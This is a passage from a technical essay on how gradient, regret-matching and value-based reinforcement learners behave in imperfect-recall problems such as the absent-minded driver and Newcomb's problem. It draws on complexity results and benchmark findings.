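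A learner that updates from individual runs can cross the boundary. At p = 0.2, four runs in five end at the first exit, and each lowers the softmax score difference θ by 0.2 times the step size. One run in 25 passes both exits and raises θ by 3.2 times the step size. The average change is −0.032 times the step size, but with a step size of 0.1, a single run past both exits lifts p from 0.2 to about 0.256. Two learners with the same starting policy and settings can therefore end up with different policies.

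The problem gets worse on longer roads. Suppose there are n identical intersections, and the driver earns 1 for leaving at the first, 0 for leaving at any later one, and 2 for passing them all. Then J(p) = 1 − p + 2pⁿ, and the boundary is at p = (1/(2n))^(1/(n−1)), which is 0.41 for three intersections, exactly ½ for four, and 0.72 for ten. A learner that starts at p = ½ finds the best plan with two or three intersections, but with five or more, its average updates lead to always exiting.

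### Is it reasonable to keep exiting?

One forum commenter used the 1-0-2 variant to argue that causal/thirding reasoning is an implausible account of rational choice. A driver whose policy is to always exit can be sure he is at the first intersection. If he continues just this once, he will still follow his policy at the second intersection and exit there, which gets him 0. He therefore exits now and gets 1, although he knows that continuing at both intersections would get him 2.

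A defender can reply that causal/thirding reasoning lacks only coordination among instances, because it also endorses always continuing, and a driver who already had that policy would keep it. The commenter thought this understated the fault, and that seems right for a person deliberating at the intersection. The instances have the same policy and see the same thing, so they only need to take the same action to coordinate.

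Although a gradient learner doesn't deliberate, its updates near p = 0 follow the causal calculation. Raising p from 0 to 0.01 loses 0.01 from missed first exits and gains only 0.0002 from runs that pass both intersections. The gain is second-order because it depends on two instances changing together. J then stays below 1 until p reaches ½, so small uphill steps from p = 0 can't reach the higher values beyond that point.

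Evidential deviation with double halving rules out always exiting, because it can coordinate instances, but only those that make the same observation.

### When two decisions must change together

A small game from the 2023 complexity paper by Tewolde and colleagues separates all three standards. The player has two information sets. In the first she chooses L, C or R, and in the second she chooses X or Y. If she starts with L, she returns to the first information set and can't tell that she has been there before. Only two runs pay anything: L, then R, then X pays 5, and R followed by Y pays 1. If each letter also stands for the probability of that action, the expected return is

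U = 5·L·R·X + R·Y.

Under the planning optimum, the agent always chooses X and splits the first choice evenly between L and R, which earns 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4. She has to randomise, as in the original driver problem.

Now suppose she always chooses C and would always choose X. This policy, (C, X), earns nothing. To reach the payoff of 5 she must depart from C twice, first to L and then to R, so no single departure helps. Every partial derivative of U is therefore zero, and the policy is stationary. But it isn't a local maximum, because if she moves a small probability ε from C and divides it equally between L and R, she earns 5ε²/4. An evidential deviation can make that change at both visits, so the policy fails the evidential/double-halving test.

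A learner exactly at (C, X) gets a return of zero in every run and never moves. A softmax learner close to it escapes, but slowly. By direct calculation, if L and R have a combined probability of 1% and the learner always chooses X, it takes about 1,000 average updates with a step size of 1 to raise that probability to 2%. Someone watching the returns during that time could easily conclude that training had finished.

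The policy (R, Y) is harder to escape. It earns 1 and passes both per-instance tests. Her return is the probability of R if she keeps Y fixed, and the probability of Y if she keeps R fixed, so she can't improve by changing only one of them. She can only reach 5/4 by changing her choices at both information sets.

By the formula for U, X earns more than Y only when the probability of L is above 1/5. For a player who almost always chooses R, shifting probability to L helps only when the probability of X is above 1/6. Near (R, Y), both probabilities are below these thresholds, so small gradient steps lead back to (R, Y). A method that fully re-optimised one information set at a time would also stop at (R, Y). Average softmax updates from a uniform starting policy do lead to the planning optimum, because L starts at probability 1/3 and X at 1/2.

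### How hard the best plan is to find

Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt that any fast learning rule can find the best plan from every starting policy. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of scheduling, routing and logic problems, for which no one has found a fast method despite decades of attempts. "Fast" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

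Tewolde and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy in an imperfect-recall problem reaches a given expected return. This holds even with a single information set and at most three moves per run. It also holds without absentmindedness, so ordinary forgetting is enough to make the problem hard. Under perfect recall, there is a fast method for computing the best plan.

Stationary points are easier to find. Under a certain condition, computing a causal/thirding equilibrium to very high precision is complete for the class CLS (continuous local search), meaning that it belongs to CLS and is as hard as any problem in it. Problems in CLS always have a solution, because one can keep improving a smooth objective until no small step helps. But this can take an extremely large number of steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. No problem in CLS is NP-hard unless a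 widely held conjecture is false.

The condition is that one can easily compute a minimum visit frequency, above zero, for every information set that a policy visits. This matters because the gradient at an information set gets smaller as visits become rarer. If a policy reaches a set once in a million runs and makes a mistake there that reduces reward by 1 per visit, the mistake changes the gradient by only a millionth. A policy can therefore behave badly in rare situations even when its gradient is nearly zero. The driver problem and the standard versions of Sleeping Beauty meet the condition.

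In the 2024 follow-up, Tewolde and colleagues compare the difficulty at two levels of precision. For rough precision, computing time may grow as a power of one over the permitted error, but for very fine precision it may grow only as a power of the number of correct digits. PLS, in the second row of the table, is a class of local search problems with discrete steps.

| What to find | Rough precision | Very fine precision |
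|---|---|---|
| Whether a planning return is reachable | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Evidential/double-halving equilibrium | Fast, if the number of actions per information set is fixed | PLS-complete, with the same limit |
| Causal/thirding equilibrium | Fast | CLS-complete, given the condition on visits |

Gradient methods with access to exact gradients can therefore get close to a stationary point in a reasonable number of steps. But no fast training method can guarantee the planning optimum in every problem, unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. Restarting from many random policies helps when a large share of starting points leads to the best plan, but this share can be small, as in the n-intersection road. Deciding whether a problem has an equilibrium with at least a given reward is also NP-hard, so a developer whose learner has stopped has no fast way, in general, to check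 whether a better stopping point exists.

These results are about the worst case, so they don't establish how often a learner does badly on problems that people want to solve.

### Sixty-one test problems

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the first benchmark for this question in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*. It has 61 problems of three kinds. Some model an agent being tested in simulation before deployment, and others are randomly generated decision trees. In the rest, the agent searches a network for members of hidden groups, remembering the members it finds but forgetting every unsuitable candidate it has checked. The largest trees in the benchmark have over 20 million nodes.

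The benchmark compares several first-order methods, which use only the gradient. The baseline is projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. AMSGrad also adapts its step sizes to past gradients. Regret matching, an algorithm from game theory, and its variant regret matching⁺ work differently, as explained below. Gurobi, a commercial solver, searches for the global optimum and, if it finishes, proves that its solution is optimal.

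Each first-order method started from 12 random policies per problem, and the reported results are medians. A run counted as converged when the first-order estimate of the gain from switching to any other policy fell to one millionth. Most runs had a four-hour limit. The gradient descent results use the best of four learning rates, and the AMSGrad results use the best of 27 settings. Regret matching needs no tuning.

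| Method | Converged (% of problems) | Best value of any method (% of problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| Regret matching⁺ | 90.2 | 70.5 |

Several methods can tie for the best value, so the last column doesn't add up to 100%. AMSGrad converged most often, but both kinds of regret matching reached the best value more often. On one search problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged after 23 minutes at a suboptimal value of 15.87. Gradient descent had reached 16.20 when it ran out of time, and regret matching converged at 16.36.

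Comparing these values with the true optimum is possible only where Gurobi finished. It never finished on testing problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. The main results include six problems with a known optimum, and the first-order methods reached it in all six. Tewolde and colleagues call this surprising, given the hardness results.

All six are testing or search problems, and in the full results the learners do less well on random problems. On one with about 7,000 nodes, Gurobi took 25 minutes to establish that the optimum was 0.53. The median was 0.49 for gradient descent and 0.50 for AMSGrad and regret matching. On a larger random problem, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing, while gradient descent reached 0.55 and the other methods 0.65. These shortfalls are modest, but medians don't show how badly a run can end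 after an unlucky start.

Much worse outcomes are possible. The benchmark's appendix uses the fact that any polynomial in the action probabilities is the expected return of some imperfect-recall problem. One example is

f(x) = (xᵏ − ε)²/ε, for x between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.1, the best policy is x = 1, which earns 8.1. But f falls from x = 0 until x reaches ε^(1/k), so a learner that starts in this range ends at x = 0 and earns 0.1. The range covers 79% of starting points when k = 10 and about 95% when k = 50. Suitable choices of ε and k make the loss relative to the optimum as large as one likes, and almost certain from a random start. As on the long road, the reward requires many instances to act alike, and small changes at first lower the payoff.

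The benchmark's methods compute exact gradients from the complete decision tree, whereas REINFORCE has to estimate them from sampled runs. The results therefore provide little evidence about how much experience a reinforcement learner would need, but better evidence about which policies gradients lead to without sampling noise.

### Regret matching takes larger steps

Regret matching treats each information set as a separate player. After each round, it takes each action's partial derivative, subtracts the average under the current policy, and adds the result to that action's running total, called its regret. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Regret matching⁺ also resets any negative regret to zero.

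By direct calculation, regret matching⁺ in the original driver problem moves from p = ½ to 1, then 0.2, 0.656, 0.664 and 0.666. It overshoots badly at first but gets within 0.001 of the planning optimum in five updates.

These large steps don't keep it from getting stuck in the 1-0-2 variant. At p = 0.2, continuing has a partial derivative of 0.8 and exiting has 1, so only exiting gets positive regret. The first update therefore moves the policy to always exiting, where it stays.

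Large steps can also affect which stopping point the method reaches, for better or worse. In one appendix example, gradient descent settles at a mediocre local maximum in the middle of the range, while regret matching jumps over it to the global optimum at one end. In another, the return is f(x) = 16x²(1 − x)². Gradient descent starting near the middle reaches the best policy, x = ½, which earns 1. Unless regret matching starts exactly at ½, its first step goes to 0 or 1. It then stays there because both ends are stationary, and earns zero, the worst possible return.

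*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory for part of this behaviour. It proves that regret matching⁺ gets within ε of satisfying the stationarity conditions in a number of rounds that grows at most as 1/ε⁴. With several information sets, this bound requires suitable starting values for the regrets, and if they all start at zero, the proven bound is 1/ε⁸. If the regrets stay bounded, the bound improves to 1/ε².

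Ordinary regret matching has no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a two-player game with shared payoffs in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions. The one useful action accumulates a large negative regret early, and regret matching does not play it until later gains have cancelled that regret. Resetting negative regrets to zero removes the delay.

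For imperfect-recall problems, the theorem guarantees that regret matching⁺ approaches causal/thirding equilibria. Always exiting is one such equilibrium in the 1-0-2 variant, so the method's failure there is consistent with the theorem.

### Learners that see only part of the state

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, tested learners that sample their own experience. To train policies in the form of small decision trees, which people can read, they hid the agent's position and let the agent either move or ask a question about where it was. The policy was memoryless: it responded only to the current observation, which recorded the answers since the last move. All positions that gave the same observation therefore formed one information set.

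The task was a grid of four cells with a goal in one corner. An ideal policy checks once whether the agent is in the left half, then moves right if it is and down if it is not. Each check also earned a small reward, which the experimenters set to 100 values between 0 and 1. They trained each algorithm 100 times at each value, for 10,000 runs per algorithm. Throughout this range of rewards, the one-check tree is the best deterministic memoryless policy.

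Most runs ended with a policy that asked nothing and always moved in the same direction. With a question reward of 0.5, Q-learning, which learns a value for each action, did this in almost all of its 100 runs. The closely related Sarsa algorithm and a basic policy gradient also rarely found the one-question tree. Versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that could use the hidden position during training found it more often, but still not reliably. All the methods succeeded consistently when the experimenters changed the question reward so that the best policy was either to ask nothing or to only ask questions.

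A second experiment covered a wide range of settings at a question reward of 0.5. Q-learning found the best memoryless policy 3% of the time, compared with 50% when the policy had access to the full state. In a separate classification task, where the agent didn't need the hidden position, the learners consistently found the best tree. Kohler and colleagues conclude that partial observability is the main obstacle. They also cite a 1994 result by Michael Littman that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard even when the environment is fully known.

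One plausible explanation is the trap at (R, Y). Asking a question helps little until the policy responds correctly to the answers, and the policy gets little practice in responding until it asks questions. But the experiment doesn't establish this explanation for the policy gradient. For some question rewards, a random mixture of moving right and moving down beats every deterministic policy. After training, the experimenters kept only the most probable action for each observation, which turns such a mixture into a policy that always moves the same way. A policy-gradient learner could therefore correctly find the mixture and still count as a failure.

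Q-learning and Sarsa have a different difficulty, because they don't follow the gradient of expected return. The value they assign to an observation depends on which hidden positions the agent tends to see it from, and those positions change whenever the policy changes at other observations.

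## Value-based learners when decision points look alike

Q-learning and Sarsa are value-based learners. They keep a table of action values, each of which estimates the return that follows a given action after a given observation, and they use this table to choose actions rather than adjusting action probabilities directly. After each decision, the learner moves the matching entry a small step towards a target, such as the return that actually followed.

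A greedy learner takes the action with the highest value. If it always did so, it would never find out about the other actions, so in practice it usually explores by taking a different action with a small probability ε. A softmax learner makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's value and τ is a temperature. It chooses almost evenly when τ is high, and when τ is near zero it is almost greedy unless two values are nearly equal. That exception matters for the absent-minded driver, whose best plan is to continue with probability 2/3.

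The driver's two intersections give the same observation, so the learner stores one value for continuing and one for exiting, and uses both values at either intersection. What it converges to depends on its update target and how it turns values into actions. All the driver figures below come from direct calculation, not published results, and assume that the learner makes small updates over many runs.

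### One entry for two intersections

Suppose first that the target is the full return, as in Monte Carlo methods. A driver with policy p makes on average p visits to the second intersection for every visit to the first, and he takes each action with the same probability at both. Each entry therefore averages the returns from the two intersections with weights 1 and p. This gives the causal/thirding values from the driver's own deliberation, (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing and 4p/(1 + p) for exiting. As with REINFORCE, the thirding weights come from the sampled visits. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) likewise defines the value of an observation as the average value of the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often the agent is in each state when it makes the observation.

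The two entries are equal only at p = 2/3, so the planning optimum is the only self-consistent policy. A policy is self-consistent if every action it takes has the highest value of those available, measured under that policy. More generally, with undiscounted full returns from every visit, the self-consistent policies are the causal/thirding equilibria, which are also the points where policy gradients can stop.

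Where the learner settles depends on how it counts visits. Some Monte Carlo methods use only the first time each action occurs in a run. The first "continue" always happens at the first intersection, so its entry rises to 4 − 3p, while the entry for exiting stays at 4p/(1 + p). The two entries are now equal at p = 0.758, which gives an expected payoff of 1.308. A learner that recorded only the first decision of each run would compare 4 − 3p with 0 and always continue, for a payoff of 1.

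Singh and colleagues also argue that when states are hidden, policies should be judged by their average payoff per time step, because there may be no policy that maximises the value of every observation at once, so discounted values give no clear ranking. If the driver starts a new trip as soon as the last one ends, and each intersection takes one step, his average payoff per step is (4p − 3p²)/(1 + p). This is highest at p ≈ 0.53, which is also the answer of the evidential thirder whose beliefs change with the policy. Per-step scoring favours short trips, so it agrees with the planning optimum only when the number of decisions doesn't depend on the policy.

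### A greedy learner cannot hold the mixture

A learner can't converge to the right self-consistent policy if it can't represent it. If the driver always exits, continuing has a value of 4 and exiting has a value of 0. If he always continues, exiting has a value of 2 and continuing has a value of 1. The learner estimates the value of the unused action from rare exploration. A greedy learner therefore keeps switching actions, because the one it isn't using soon has the higher estimated value.

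The learner spends much more time preferring to continue than preferring to exit. While it prefers to continue, it exits only when exploring, so its estimated value of exiting rises slowly. Once exiting looks better, nearly every run ends at the first intersection with a return of 0, which quickly lowers that estimate, and the learner goes back to continuing. With ε = 0.05, it prefers to continue in about 91% of runs and earns 1.01 on average. With ε = 0.01, the figures are 98% and 1.001.

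Switching policies between runs is a poor substitute for randomising within them, because an almost deterministic policy rarely continues and then exits on the same trip. Singh and colleagues show the general advantage of randomising with an example in which two indistinguishable states require opposite actions. The right action gives a reward of R and leads to the other state, while the wrong one gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. A deterministic memoryless policy earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing each action by a fair coin flip gives an average reward of zero, so its advantage grows without bound as R increases.

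A softmax learner can settle on a mixture because a small change in its values changes its behaviour only slightly. Its choice probabilities move away from one half only when the values differ, so it stops a little short of the planning optimum of 2/3. With full returns, it settles at p = 0.58 when the temperature is 1 and at 0.65 when it is 0.1, and it approaches the optimum as the temperature falls towards zero.

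Another remedy is to keep the policy separate from the values and move it a small fraction of the way towards the greedy action after each evaluation. With full returns, this keeps the driver's p near 2/3, but it doesn't work for every problem. *The act of remembering* (2020) analyses a 1995 algorithm of this type on a task where the agent must learn to use an external memory. Starting from uniform choices, the algorithm converges to a suboptimal policy even when its action values are exact.

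Perkins and Pendrith (2002) prove in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* that both algorithms always have at least one fixed point, a set of values that the updates leave unchanged on average, provided that action probabilities change continuously with the values. Softmax meets this condition, but greedy choice doesn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner reaches a fixed point or that the policy there is good.

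### Using the next estimate in place of the return

Most value-based learners bootstrap, which means they use their own estimate for the next observation in place of the rewards still to come, instead of waiting for the full return. Sarsa's target, for example, is the immediate reward plus its current estimate of the value of the next action it takes. In ordinary problems, where the observation identifies the state, bootstrapping is usually a good tradeoff because the estimate is less noisy than the return and becomes accurate over time.

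For the driver it goes wrong at one step. When he continues at the first intersection, he arrives at the second, from which his true prospects are 4 − 3p. But the table has no entry for the second intersection. It has one estimate for "an intersection", which we can call V, and V averages over both. The entries become

- continue: (V + p·1)/(1 + p)
- exit: 4p/(1 + p)

where V = p × (continue value) + (1 − p) × (exit value). Solving these together gives V = 4p − 3p². The difference between the entries is then

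[(4p − 3p²) + p − 4p]/(1 + p) = p(1 − 3p)/(1 + p).

This is zero at p = 1/3, so a softmax Sarsa learner with a low temperature settles there and earns 1. That is no better than always continuing, and a quarter less than the planning optimum.

At the planning optimum, full returns give both actions a value of 1.6. Bootstrapping leaves exiting at 1.6 but lowers continuing to 1.2, because it values the move to the second intersection at 4/3 when it is really worth 2. A learner that starts at p = 2/3 therefore exits more and more often. At p = 1/3, an instance that knew the true averages would prefer to continue, since continuing is worth 2.5 and exiting is worth 1. The policy therefore fails the causal/thirding test and both of the stricter tests.

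The bootstrapped values are also the correct values for a different road, one with a single intersection. Continuing there leads to the motel with probability p/(1 + p) and otherwise back to the same intersection, as though the driver could pass the first intersection repeatedly. The learner applies thirding weights to its current position and again to its next one, even though a driver who has just continued at the first intersection must be at the second. The imaginary road also changes whenever the policy does, because its transition probabilities depend on p.

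Singh and colleagues prove that TD(0), the simplest bootstrapping method, converges in general to the solution of equations in which visit-weighted averages replace the hidden states. In their example, two observations both lead, with no immediate payoff, to the same third observation. One of the first two reliably leads to a payoff of 2 a step later, and the other doesn't. TD(0) gives them the same value because it updates each one using only the immediate payoff and the value of the observation they share.

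### Critics

An actor-critic method combines a policy gradient with a learned value. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V. In the one-step version, the actor credits each action with the immediate reward plus the critic's estimate for the next observation. REINFORCE gave the driver an average slope of (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, with one term for each intersection. The one-step critic puts V in place of 4 − 3p, and the slope becomes

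(4p − 3p²) − 3p = p(1 − 3p).

The learner therefore ends at 1/3, just as Sarsa does, even though it looks like a policy-gradient method.

Training the critic on full returns instead of bootstrapped targets only partly solves the problem. Its estimate becomes the true average over visits, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), and the actor settles at p = 5/9, worth 1.296. This estimate is as accurate as a single number for both intersections can be, but it is still the wrong value for the actor to use after a "continue", because the intersection reached by continuing is always the second.

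Either of two changes restores 2/3. The actor can use full returns and subtract the critic's estimate only as a baseline. Alternatively, the critic can see which intersection the driver is at, even though the policy can't. Its estimate after continuing is then the correct value, 4 − 3p. Researchers call this design an asymmetric critic, and developers can often use one in simulation, where the hidden state is available during training.

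*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) calls the error aliasing bias. In its example, an agent stands at one of two doors and can swap doors or enter. One room holds a treasure and the other a tiger, and both are dark. The agent can tell the doors apart, so it can act optimally from its current observation alone. But it observes only darkness in either room, so one-step bootstrapping assigns the two doors the same value, and the agent can't use the learned values to choose between them.

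*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) likewise separates the loss due to a learned critic from the loss due to a memoryless policy. Its control is a critic that sees the full state, and it calculates exactly how far the ordinary critic's bias moves the stationary points, where earlier analyses had given upper bounds. The ranking in its title is reversed for the absent-minded driver, where forgetting lowers the best return from 4 to 4/3 and a one-step critic loses a further 1/3.

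Similarly, the asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that Kohler and colleagues tested keep a second table for the hidden states and draw their targets from it, which removes the error caused by aliased targets. These versions were still unreliable, so aliased targets can't be the only problem.

### Q-learning depends on how it explores

Q-learning's target is the immediate reward plus the highest value available at the next observation, regardless of what the learner does next. In a fully observed problem, this lets it learn the best policy while following another, as long as it tries every action often enough. Singh and colleagues show that no algorithm can do this when states are hidden, because the exploring policy affects how often each hidden state produces a given observation. They prove that Q-learning still converges if the exploring policy is fixed, but to values that depend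 on that policy.

In the driver problem, let b be the fixed probability of continuing while the learner explores. As before, exiting has the value 4b/(1 + b). If b is below 1/3, continuing has the higher value, 1, so Q-learning recommends always continuing. If b is above 1/3, it recommends always exiting. A learner that explores by flipping a fair coin ends with values of 1.33 for exiting and 1.22 for continuing. It therefore recommends always exiting, the worst policy, which earns 0, even though flipping the coin earned 1.25 per run on average.

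If the learner instead chooses actions with a low-temperature softmax over its values, its equilibrium is p = 1/3, the same as Sarsa's. The two methods use different targets, but the targets match when the two action values are equal, because the maximum then equals the average.

*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025) extends the convergence proof to versions of Q-learning that add a term, such as an entropy bonus, to keep the policy from becoming deterministic. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of a task with hidden states.) The learner may act on any summary of its history, the simplest being its latest observation. What the learner converges to still depends on the policy it explores with.

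### Mixing in the full return

Many learners mix bootstrapping and full returns, weighted by a number λ between 0 and 1. After the driver continues at the first intersection, his target is (1 − λ) times the estimate V plus λ times the payoff he goes on to receive. This is one-step bootstrapping at λ = 0 and the full return at λ = 1.

The same steps as before give V = (1 + λ)(4p − 3p²)/(1 + λp). The two actions have equal values when

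(1 − λ)V + λ(4 − 3p) = 3p,

which simplifies to 3(1 + λ)p² + (3λ − 1)p − 4λ = 0. The positive solution gives the policy where a softmax learner with a very low temperature settles.

| λ | Probability of continuing | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.470 | 1.217 |
| 0.25 | 0.551 | 1.293 |
| 0.5 | 0.613 | 1.325 |
| 0.95 | 0.663 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

With only a little of the full return mixed in, at λ = 0.1, the learner recovers almost two thirds of the loss. At λ = 0.95, the remaining loss is too small to show in the table. An actor-critic method gives the same results if both the actor and the critic use λ.

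Experiments on harder problems support the same conclusion. *Learning Policies with External Memory* reports that Q-learning often does badly when states are hidden, whereas John Loch and Satinder Singh found that Sarsa(λ) often does very well. Perkins (2002) reports in *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization* that Loch and Singh's version with λ = 0.9 quickly and consistently found the best policy in a small grid world with hidden positions.

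The driver's road is an easy case, though, because only one more decision separates the first intersection from the payoff. In a longer episode, a reward that arrives k decisions later has weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.95 and k = 50, that is about 8%, and the remaining weight falls on the value estimates at the decisions in between. If those estimates average over situations that are indistinguishable to the policy, most of the bias returns.

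### Optimal policies that learners abandon

Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, show that bootstrapping can also fail when, unlike in the driver's problem, the best policy is deterministic and no observation ever repeats. They presented the results at a conference the following year as *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*.

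The agent chooses 0 or 1 at A, then 0 or 1 at B without recalling its choice at A. It receives all of its reward at the end.

| | 0 at B | 1 at B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 at A | 1 | −2 |
| 1 at A | 0 | 2 |

Choosing 1 both times earns 2, the best possible return, and a learner using full returns would keep both choices. One-step Q-learning can't stay at this policy even if it starts there, because both actions at A lead to B without reward and so get the same value. Once the learner takes them about equally often, action 0 at B averages 0.5 and action 1 averages 0, so it switches to 0 at B. Its return then drifts between 1 and 0. An n-step bootstrapped target has the same problem if n − 1 extra states separate A from B.

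Raising λ doesn't remove the problem either. In another example, runs start at A or B with equal probability. From A the learner can take a sure reward of 0.97 and stop, or go on to C and get 1. Runs from B also go to C but get 0 there. The estimate for C is at most 0.5, so with λ = 0.9 going on from A appears to be worth at most 0.95, and the learner takes the 0.97 instead. After that, nearly all visits to C come from B, so the estimate for C falls towards zero and going on from A appears to be worth even less, about 0.9. For every λ below 1, some sure reward smaller than 1 leads to the same mistake.

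In contrast to these results, Pendrith and McGarity prove a positive one for learning from full returns. If a policy is optimal and there is no discounting, changing its behaviour at a single observation cannot raise the value that a first-visit Monte Carlo method gives it there. Their proof changes the behaviour at every occurrence of the observation, so the deviation is evidential. The driver's every-visit averages reflect a change at one visit at a time, which is a causal deviation, but the same conclusion holds because every planning optimum is also a causal/thirding equilibrium.

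The guarantee fails under discounting, even with full returns, because a value-based learner has the same defect as the policy-gradient implementations that omit the outer discount. Pendrith and McGarity give an example in which the best action at an observation differs between early and late arrivals, so the learner can prefer an action that lowers the discounted return from the start. A driver who learns from discounted full returns balances at 4γ/(3 + 3γ), as those implementations do.

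### An error that helps

Bootstrapping changes where a learner ends up, but it doesn't always make the result worse. On the 1-0-2 road, where the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0 and driving past both pays 2, a policy gradient that starts with p below 1/4 ends at always exiting. With a one-step critic, V is again the expected return, now 1 − p + 2p². The actor's slope is V − 1 at the first intersection and +2p from the second, which add up to

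(−p + 2p²) + 2p = p + 2p².

This is positive for every p above zero, so the learner reaches the best plan, always continuing, from any starting policy that sometimes continues. The true value of reaching the second intersection is only 2p, which is near zero when the driver almost always exits. The critic then estimates it at about 1, because most of the visits it averages over are to the first intersection, where the driver takes the good exit. This overestimate moves the learner across the dip in J, where a learner following the exact gradient would turn back.

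This is luck, because the same mistake made the original driver exit too often. So a one-step learner's policy isn't evidence of which policy the gradient of expected return leads to, even when the learner's policy is optimal.

### Redefining the value, or adding memory

Perkins defines an action's value by having the agent take the action every time it makes that observation in the run, rather than once before returning to its policy, as in the usual definition. The value counts only the rewards after the first occurrence of the observation, discounted from the start of the run. Under this definition, a deterministic policy is greedy with respect to its own values if and only if changing its action at any single observation would not improve its expected return.

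His algorithm, MCESP, picks one observation and one action to test, keeps to that choice for a whole run, and updates the value from the full return. Applied to the driver, it would compare always continuing, worth 1, with always exiting, worth 0, and stay with continuing. The oscillation disappears because each value is now the value of a policy the learner could adopt, as with an evidential deviation. But MCESP considers only deterministic policies, so it never finds the randomized policy worth 4/3.

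It can also stop too early, since it changes the action for only one observation at a time. In Pendrith and McGarity's game, choosing 0 at both A and B earns 1, and changing just one of those choices earns less. The grid world in which Perkins tested MCESP has 256 deterministic memoryless policies. Of these, 118 can never reach an end state, and 17 of those are local optima because every neighbouring policy is equally bad.

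If the designer can give the learner some memory, a more direct option is to run Q-learning on a fixed window of recent observations and actions. A driver who remembered just his last action would know which intersection he was at and could earn 4 on every trip. Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning on such a window converges to the optimum of an approximate model, and they bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one with full memory. The bounds rely on recent history revealing enough about the hidden state. *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory* (2025) gives error bounds for learners that approximate the values instead of storing a full table. These guarantees don't help when the problem itself rules out memory, as it does for copies of a program that can't communicate.

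## Value-based learners when the environment responds to the policy

In the absent-minded driver problem, the payoff of a trip depends only on the turns the driver takes, not on how likely he was to take them. In other environments, the payoff also depends on the policy itself, because someone has read, predicted or heard about it. A value-based learner in such an environment can estimate every action's value correctly and still settle on the worst available policy.

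The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000 (two-boxing). The agent knows that a reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two standard principles conflict here. Taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. But taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, and the expected payoff conditional on each choice is higher for one-boxing if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing, while evidential decision theory is usually taken to recommend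 one-boxing. When critics object that two-boxers end up poorer, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that someone who expects to face the problem should become disposed to one-box beforehand. Training gives a program its dispositions, so both causal and evidential theorists could want training to produce a learner that one-boxes.

*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) disputes some philosophers' dismissal of the problem as one that no real agent could face. Their objection is less convincing for software, since anyone with a copy of a program can study what it would do.

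### Payoffs that depend on probabilities

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomb-like decision process to study such cases. It extends an ordinary Markov decision process by letting the next state and the reward depend directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, as well as on the current state and the action.

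Their practical example is a self-driving car. Suppose it chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. Careful driving may well perform better, because it prevents accidents and takes only slightly more time. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they always drive carefully, other drivers may cut them off. The daily experiment measures how well careful driving works under a mixed policy, which can differ from how well it works when the car always drives carefully.

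Bell and colleagues use smaller payoffs for Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. The predictor knows p but can't foresee the agent's random draw, so it predicts one-boxing with probability p, independently of the agent's actual choice.

| | Predicts one-boxing (probability p) | Predicts two-boxing (probability 1 − p) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
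| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 5 + 10p |

Two-boxing is worth 5 more under every policy. The expected payoff of the policy as a whole is

p·10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

Raising p by 0.01 lowers the payoff by 0.05 through the agent's own action and raises it by 0.10 through the prediction. An action's value under a given policy includes only the loss, because it is calculated with the policy, and therefore the prediction, held fixed. The driver's learner didn't have this problem, because every use of his policy was a decision that the learner recorded. Here the policy affects the payoff through both the predictor and the agent, but the learner records only the agent's action.

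### Where a learner can settle

A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following this policy. This is the self-consistency condition from the previous section, except that payoffs can now depend on the policy. Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability into decision theory as a test of whether you would still want to perform an act after deciding on it and taking that decision as evidence. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and each sampled action as the act.

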